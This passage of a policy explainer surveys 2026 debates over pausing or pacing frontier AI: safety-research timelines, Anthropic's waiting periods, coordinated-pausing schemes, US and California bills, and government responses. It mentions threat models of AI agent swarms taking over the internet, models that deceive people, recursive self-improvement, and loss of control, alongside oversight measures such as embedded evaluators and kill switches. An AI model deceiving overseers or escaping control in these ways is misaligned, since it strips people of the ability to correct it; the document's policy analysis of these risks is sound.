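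Without better safety methods, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the developer devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months, which leaves the regulator some slack before the 30-month deadline. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

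If safety research is productive enough, waiting is well worth the delay. One policy is to do only safety research at first, then develop at the normal pace and use the chips that accumulated in the meantime for more safety work. Even at the lowest productivity at which this policy keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

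Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the companies don't know either. If the research turns out to be too slow, someone will have to choose between a higher risk of catastrophe and losing the lead to a rival country.

### Would a halt need a surveillance state?

Even if governments should decide in principle, the power they would need might be a bigger threat than the AI. Hendrycks heard this objection on a panel at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in November 2026. He had called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Developers could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making them more reliable and secure and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. He said that because companies had blocked milder rules,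 "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

This looks exaggerated as a description of the first years of Hendrycks's pause. With a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would mainly have to watch some enormous company-owned data centers. Governments already watch nuclear plants and drug factories closely without spying on everyone else.

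Hodak's objection becomes more serious as the compute ceiling falls. At 10²⁴ FLOP, an illegal run could fit in an ordinary building. Better algorithms would push any long halt toward a lower ceiling, and the MIRI draft adds limits on research, which require officials to watch people as well as chips. A government that monitors what its scientists think about, teach and publish could easily use the same powers against its critics. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause on the largest runs and much stronger against a thirty-year halt.

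Bostrom has the same worry. He lists a shift toward totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong, and thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban would carry some risk of it. A loosely enforced ban would also be dangerous, because development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. A worldwide ban might also never end, since nobody could continue the work anywhere and show that it was safe. Bostrom suggests this could happen without anyone intending it if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because it would suit each generation of leaders to wait a few more decades.

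Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course is riskier. They argue that without a halt, whoever controls advanced AI could use it for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression, and so gain extreme power over everyone else. A dictator who wants to watch a whole population today needs many thousands of loyal officials, some of whom may refuse, but a dictator with a sufficiently capable AI would not need them.

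This is a good reply to people who think that leaving AI alone preserves freedom. It is less convincing as a defense of the draft, because the agreement leaves existing models in use, and a government could do a great deal of surveillance with them. The government would also have a new inspectorate. How dangerous this combination is depends largely on what powers the inspectors have and how long those powers last. Inspectors who may check only chips, under a law that expires unless legislators renew it, threaten freedom much less than officials who can question any researcher under a law with no end date.

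### Resilience instead of a halt

Some critics think the whole argument gives too much importance to whether a model exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what models can do. They are starting a non-profit research organization, STABL, to study these human and organizational bottlenecks.

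Kapoor and colleagues criticize both AI executives and the industry's opponents. Many executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest opponents share that belief, so they treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. Other critics want to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

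Even if AI makes drug discovery much faster, clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how regulators could speed up drug testing without making it less safe, whereas an enthusiast may ignore the trials and a sceptic may cite them as proof that little will change.

They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a range of defenses that do not depend on keeping such models from people who would misuse them. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defenses. For example, a hospital with secure backups can survive a cyberattack regardless of which model was used to write it and whether that model's developer had permission to train it.

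This approach still gives governments plenty to do, and it avoids some of the hardest problems with a halt, such as finding secret data centers and persuading China to sign an agreement. It also works against models that stay below a compute ceiling.

Resilience helps people recover from a disaster, but they could not recover from permanently losing control of a superintelligence, which is the outcome that most worries supporters of a halt. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had produced. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. Institutions may have time to adapt if this gap persists,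 but if it closes within a year or two, they may not, and the extra time from a halt would be much more valuable.

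## When developers ask for a slowdown, who do they say should decide?

In 2026, people at several of the companies that a halt would restrict began asking for more time. Like PauseAI, they warn about loss of control and want governments involved. But their documents are much less clear than PauseAI's about who would have the final say, and most don't include a request for anyone to stop.

### Pausing together

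Soon after the six-month letter, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a way for developers to pause together, but only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons. The paper cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that a developer should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Suppose company A's half-trained model fails. A stops training it and secures it against theft. When companies B and C learn of the failure, they stop developing similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and hold back related research. A finds out why its model failed and tries to make it safer. Training resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause.

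The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
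| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because a developer could ignore pressure to pause or run the tests so that its models pass. A contract between developers would be firmer, but a developer could pay the penalty and keep training. The contract might also break antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back better products resemble a cartel.

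Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor close to the best balance between what society needs and what developers might accept. But it would let a private organisation that voters cannot replace make a decision that could cost a company billions of dollars. They also argue that democratic institutions need to be involved if a model's capabilities seriously threaten public safety. By that reasoning, the mutual auditor looks like a stopgap until a legislature passes the fourth version.

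Even under the fourth version, developers may train any model by default until one fails a test. A regulator would then decide when a dangerous model's training may continue, whereas PauseAI wants an agency to decide whether training may start. Alaga and Schuett also don't specify which results count as a failure or which models count as "similar", and if "similar" is defined loosely, one failed test could stop the whole industry.

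### The option to slow down

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote Anthropic's 4 June 2026 report on AI that speeds up AI research (Quartz, 2026). They looked beyond single dangerous models and thought the world would be better off with an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that alignment research and society could keep up.

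Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree, under rules that everyone could verify. This position is weaker than the headline of The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) suggests.

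Somebody has to decide on behalf of "the world" before it can use the option to slow down. The report discusses developers agreeing, which suggests that the companies would decide, but its comparison with nuclear arms control suggests that governments would. Anthropic planned to bring together officials, scientists, advocacy groups and rival companies to work out how such a system could operate. This left the question of who should decide to later discussions, which Anthropic, itself a developer, would convene.

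Within a week, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that was clearer about the state's role. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The essay compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. Such slowness is a difficulty for anyone who wants legislatures to decide, but Amodei still asked for more legislation.

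The employees' statement of July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The government could do all of this without restricting which models developers may train.

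The statement says that "industry, government, and society at large" may need to buy time, but it does not specify which of them would decide this or what should happen if they disagreed. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, because the signatories' own comments differ. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever thought the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

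Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until "shared safety bars" existed, which would leave the decision to companies at first. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

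### What Anthropic has promised, and what it asks of others

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which their models improve. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's in July could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

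Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he added five principles for legislation and listed things Anthropic was already doing. Parekh describes both sets of measures in detail.

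The proposals in the two essays depend on different people:

| Who has to act | What they would do |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic alone | Admit outside evaluators; wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones; delay its next pre-training run by at least six weeks; hold back general releases until its filters against misuse improve |
| Developers in democracies together | Set common safety standards and limit the pace of progress, with legal help from governments |
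| A legislature | Require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and gains in safety that match gains in capability |
| Several governments | Coordinate on AI safety with China and other authoritarian states |

Only the measures in the first row are in effect, and no law requires them. Amodei describes the recent ones as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. The delay to the next training run is a pause in the ordinary sense, though it covers only one company and one generation of models. Amodei said no incident had caused it. Anthropic would extend the delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, so the company both sets the condition for ending the delay and decides whether it has met that condition.

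These steps do slow Anthropic down. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

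The waiting period, the newest idea, is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security research during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's wait is 14 days, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and presents the gap as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep pace.

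The gap matters more when models follow each other quickly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from AI at a critical level of capability. The waits would then add at most:

- 6 × 14 = 84 days under Anthropic's own rule
- 6 × 60 = 360 days under the shorter legal wait
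- 6 × 90 = 540 days under the longer one

In September, Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, the legal wait could add roughly a year, while Anthropic's own wait would add less than three months. The true delays would be shorter, because researchers could use older models to keep improving the next one while they waited.

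Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had proposed a much stricter rule in June. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access to it. Other companies could then catch up, but nobody could use the best model to advance the frontier. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, but he argued that a leading company that sincerely wanted to would accept such a rule. Anthropic now follows the first half of the rule for two weeks at a time.

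### How pacing differs from a halt

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A 90-day waiting period delays each model but doesn't prevent it from arriving. The MIRI draft, by contrast, prohibits any model above the compute ceiling unless somebody grants an exemption or changes the ceiling.

The same essay says that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". People could have a large say in how hospitals and police forces use AI but none in whether a company trains a more dangerous model. In Part 2, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to the company as well.

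Amodei's view of pausing is less favorable than the June report's, but the two are compatible, because a person can want the world to have an emergency option to pause and still oppose using it. However, Amodei also considers a pause infeasible, and if he is right, having the option is of little use.

His legislative principles go further than "pacing" suggests. Parekh reports that the second would let government agencies or licensed private testers block internal training as well as releases. The fifth would set thresholds that block the training or deployment of more capable models without matching gains in safety and security. If the safety research failed, such a model would stay illegal indefinitely, as it would under a prohibition. The developer would have to prove its case to someone else, who would judge the evidence.

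On paper, the November plan gives public authorities more power over training than the six-month letter did, since the letter let developers resume under protocols they had helped to write. How much more depends on details that the principles leave open. A government agency with firm thresholds could refuse a model that its developer wanted to build, but a private tester might never refuse one if developers chose it, paid it and helped to set its thresholds.

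Amodei prefers pacing to a halt partly because he thinks the danger depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make the danger "very small". He also wants AI's medical benefits and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the claim about risk more than he argues for it. This claim is the main point of disagreement between Amodei and supporters of a halt. Going slowly makes sense if it gives developers time for careful work that can make the next model safe. Yudkowsky believes nobody knows what that work would consist of, in which case going slowly would only delay the disaster slightly.

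Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 would not save a driver who can't see the edge, he argues, so the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that 50 overstated the slowdown and changed it to 85. The comparison assumes that the edge is close and that the driver learns nothing on the way, which Amodei would dispute.

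Amodei also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023. He thinks developers would have had little use for the extra time because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He says current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

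This is a fair criticism of the six-month letter, but it is not a reason to prefer pacing to a halt today. Most of the proposed halts would leave current models running, so researchers could study those models for years. They might eventually need more capable ones, since the hardest alignment problems may not appear in today's models. But that need is not urgent if there really is so much to learn from existing models.

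### Can the leader write the rules?

Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed with the September essay within hours. Parekh says Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Agreeing was easy because it did not oblige anyone's company to slow down.

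Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed essays by tech executives, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei is sincere, and agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he thinks Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, and that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November.

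Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's best argument is that evaluators invited by Anthropic lack those supervisors' power. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, Karpf says, and listen to them because the government can impose huge fines. Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the non-profit Amodei named as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

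Money could also weaken the evaluators' independence. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators do similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to be checking. If they earn as much as the staff, he suspects the money would come from Anthropic's own backers. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light.

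Part 2 addresses some of this. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to give testers the power to block a model. Mowshowitz also quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted only to regulate itself would have little reason to ask for any of this. But until Congress acts, the evaluators are in the position Karpf describes.

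Karpf also says that Amodei asks for rules Anthropic already follows, so that the burden falls on its competitors. Anthropic does already follow the rule on evaluators, but a legal waiting period of 60 days would be more than four times as long as the one it observes.

Others suspect the leading developers of trying to protect their position, since they would stay ahead if every company slowed down equally. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat". In June, White House officials and people elsewhere in the industry had already accused Anthropic of using safety to slow its rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June report came out days after Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

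Amodei gave these critics some evidence when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But his November rules would not obviously protect Anthropic's position. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the company whose new model was most useful for research would lose the most from waiting. A smaller company could use the time to catch up, although it would face the same rules once it did.

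The second of the September steps, an agreement among companies, deserves more suspicion. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are legally challenging, which is the antitrust problem Alaga and Schuett encountered in 2023. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". With an exemption, a few companies could legally decide among themselves how fast AI improves. They would not need an exemption if Congress limited the pace, because each company would be obeying the law.

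TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that the Chinese government dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

The charge has some basis in the text, though China has an obvious interest in making it. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Under his plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards among themselves, and the United States would keep its export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation. The MIRI draft would let China veto any change to the limits, whereas Amodei offers it talks. A Chinese official could reasonably read that offer as an invitation to help set the pace of AI development on terms that require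 China to stay behind.

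## How have governments answered the call for a halt?

Amodei's speed limits and PauseAI's prohibition both require a government to enact them. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither, though its members had proposed a moratorium on new data centers, a permanent ban on superintelligence and three bills to regulate frontier models. California legislators followed with bills of their own on 7 December, while the White House, China and Britain were mostly discussing principles.

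Nearly all of these measures would let officials stop something, but they differ in what officials could stop. The campaigns want governments to have the power to forbid a developer from training a model. If a government can only inspect a finished model, or delay or set conditions on its release, the company still decides whether to build it.

### The moratorium bills

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill's findings quote the six-month letter at length, including the line about unelected tech leaders, and then quote the Statement on Superintelligence.

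Despite these quotations, the bill would only limit how much larger training runs could get, without stopping any training. It would ban building new AI data centers and upgrading existing ones, but existing sites could keep running. PauseAI's plan to pause the chip supply would have a similar effect.

The conditions for lifting the moratorium are unusually specific. Congress would have to pass laws under which the federal government approves AI products before release, workers share in the gains from AI, and communities can reject a nearby data center. One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium. If Congress did nothing, the moratorium would continue, whereas today building can continue unless Congress acts. Even proof that AI was safe would not end the moratorium if Congress had not settled its disagreements over union jobs and electricity bills.

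The bill also addresses the worry that other countries would race ahead. From the day it became law, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Allies would therefore lose access to American chips until they adopted laws that the United States itself did not yet have.

Sanders went further in September with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who violated either could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

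The bill announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would give the government the power to forbid training. The announcement's case for the bill relies partly on promises that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each made to stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. Sanders and Casar argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise, so Congress should hold them to it.

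The ban on superintelligence has no lifting condition, so only a later act of Congress could end it. That makes it stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would let a ban be lifted given scientific consensus and public buy-in. The pause on other advanced AI is much easier to end, because the agency only has to exist and publish clear rules, and nobody has to show that AI has become safer. A president who wanted to win an AI race could appoint someone to write lax rules quickly, and one who opposed AI could leave the rules unwritten for years.

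The bill's definition of superintelligence is also surprisingly broad, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify, in which case the agency would have to supervise their destruction. That is probably not the intention, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and hoped AI would bring "medical breakthroughs".

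Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban extends to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a model's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators can look for some of these abilities in weaker models, which partly solves the problem that nobody can recognize a superintelligence before it exists. But a model that can write a convincing lie can deceive people, so the ban could also cover many existing models.

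After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the agency before developing a model and get its approval before releasing the model to the public. It is unclear whether they would also need approval to start development. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 policy brief is similarly unclear about whether its risk assessments would need approval.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for tighter rules, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the government would have to seek such an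 agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower measure, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties. Because the bill targets one way of developing models, a developer could presumably still train a larger model if people did the research.

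### What the three regulatory bills would forbid

None of the bills that Hashim and colleagues took most seriously in December would impose a halt. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in force and has no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, officials might have to justify each decision to block a model from scratch, and developers would struggle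 to predict what officials would accept.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The requirement is also close to the deployment licence that the Future of Life Institute wanted when the six months in its pause letter ran out. It would meet half of PauseAI's request, which is for an agency that approves both training runs and deployments.

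A licence to release a model would not cover its use inside the company, such as Anthropic's early use of Mythos Preview. Schiff seems aware of this problem. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and says the law should require them. A monitor could report what staff were doing with an unreleased model, but would not necessarily be able to stop them.

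The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft's most important provision would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Training compute is the most obvious input. Suppose a company's largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, and its bound allowed training compute to double each year. Its largest run next year could use up to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ would be illegal even if the finished model would have been harmless.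 A bound that allowed no growth would be a compute ceiling like the one in the MIRI draft, but it would apply to only one country.

How much power this provision gives the state depends on who chooses the bound. "Specify" can be read as letting each company propose its own bound, which the government then enforces. The company would still decide how fast to go if CAISI had to accept its proposal, but CAISI could stop training altogether if it could reject proposals until the bound was low enough. Hashim and colleagues think the draft would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, partly because CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight".

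Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. If Amodei's September 2026 warning was right, a swarm of agents could have taken over the internet a year before then.

The legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once. Jacobs describes these as "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They would be useful if a model was already breaking into other companies' systems, but much harder to use against a model that a company only planned to train, because a plan rarely poses an immediate danger.

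| Bill | What the government could forbid | At what stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Before construction |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing superintelligence and, during the pause, other advanced AI | Before training |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Models it considers dangerous | After evaluation |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing a model without approval | After training, before release |
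| SAFE AI Act, draft | Exceeding a bound on capabilities or inputs; releasing an unacceptably dangerous model | During development; before release |

Other bills deal with models that already exist. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

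Some groups that campaign for a halt ask Congress for less. On 16 September the Future of Life Institute joined the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports and other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. They called this the minimum they would expect, so the letter doesn't show that the institute has given up on a prohibition. But a law could meet them all and still let a developer start any training run it liked. The SAFE AI Act comes close to meeting the three demands.

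### Why Congress has not acted

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. When the Associated Press asked senators that week whether any AI bill would move, members of both parties said no. Rick Scott, a Republican, listed Congress's unfinished business and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Stanciuc (2026) recounts these responses in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* and adds that the stall was unusual because the heads of the leading developers were asking for rules.

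The summer's breaches apparently did not count as such a moment. If Warner is right that Congress needs a disaster to persuade it, it may decide too late, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants legislators to decide on training.

The politics changed somewhat in November, when the Democrats won back control of Congress, starting in January. But the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed lapses, so Sanders and the others would have to introduce theirs again. To become law, the bills would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Only one Republican has put her name to the SAFE AI Act, which is far milder than a ban on superintelligence.

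Hashim and colleagues still see a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, because none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Their publication also commissioned a poll in which voters wanted the next president, who takes office in January 2029, to back a slowdown in AI.

### California's speed limits

PauseAI had singled out California as a place that could act without waiting for the federal government. On 7 December two state senators proposed measures to slow self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package also covers human oversight, safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns.

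Jerry McNerney's bill, the closest of the California proposals to a moratorium, would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Its effect depends on what counts as self-improvement, which The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes as AI improving itself without human intervention. If a model designs an experiment, writes the code and interprets the results while an engineer clicks "approve" at each step, the pause would not apply on a narrow reading, because a person has intervened. A broad reading could cover almost everything developers now do, since their researchers rely on AI every day.

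Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would give the decision to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires. If AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, the office could limit frontier research and development, restrict the use of AI to automate research, or delay a company's internal use of a new model. It could also make developers use a share of their computing power to reduce risks. State attorney general Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over losing control of its models, supports the bill.

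The bill would also cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to self-improvement, and the office would adjust the cap every quarter (The San Francisco Focal, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). A cap on a share is weaker than it sounds, because the total keeps growing. With an invented cap of 20%:

- a company with 500,000 chips may use 100,000 of them for self-improvement
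- once it has 1,000,000 chips, it may use 200,000

The office would have to cut the cap to 10% to hold the amount steady. Quarterly reviews make that possible, but leaving the cap alone would let self-improvement speed up.

Becker's bill gives the state some conditional power over training itself. The office could presumably set a research limit that ruled out a planned training run, but until it acted, developers could train whatever they liked within the cap. McNerney's pause would not require a finding that AI was moving too fast.

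Both bills are at the start of the legislative process. The argument in Washington over state laws matters to them because a federal law might override them. The original FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards, might have done so. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so California could go further than Congress.

### The White House and China

The Trump administration has taken power over releases, as it did with Mythos and GPT-5.6, and has avoided taking any over training. Its newest demand concerns inspection. The White House SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake".)

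Trump objects to international control in principle. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States was winning the AI race by a lot. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call. Anyone who believes this has little reason to accept the MIRI draft, which would give China a veto over when America could resume training.

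China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington the same week. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Khanna asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be easier to reach.

The two governments agreed that month to open a channel for talks on AI safety. Reports of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November mentioned "minimum guardrails", but at the meeting Trump again opposed global rules. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. But it gives neither government a say over what the other's companies train. Guardrails might, but only if the two governments wrote down what the guardrails forbade and how each would check on the other.

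Still, every treaty that would halt frontier training depends on these two governments, and inspections have to start with talks. Khanna's request would be a reasonable next step, because a government that has never let foreign inspectors into a data center is unlikely to start by letting them approve its training runs.

### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November, nine days after PauseAI's largest London march, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

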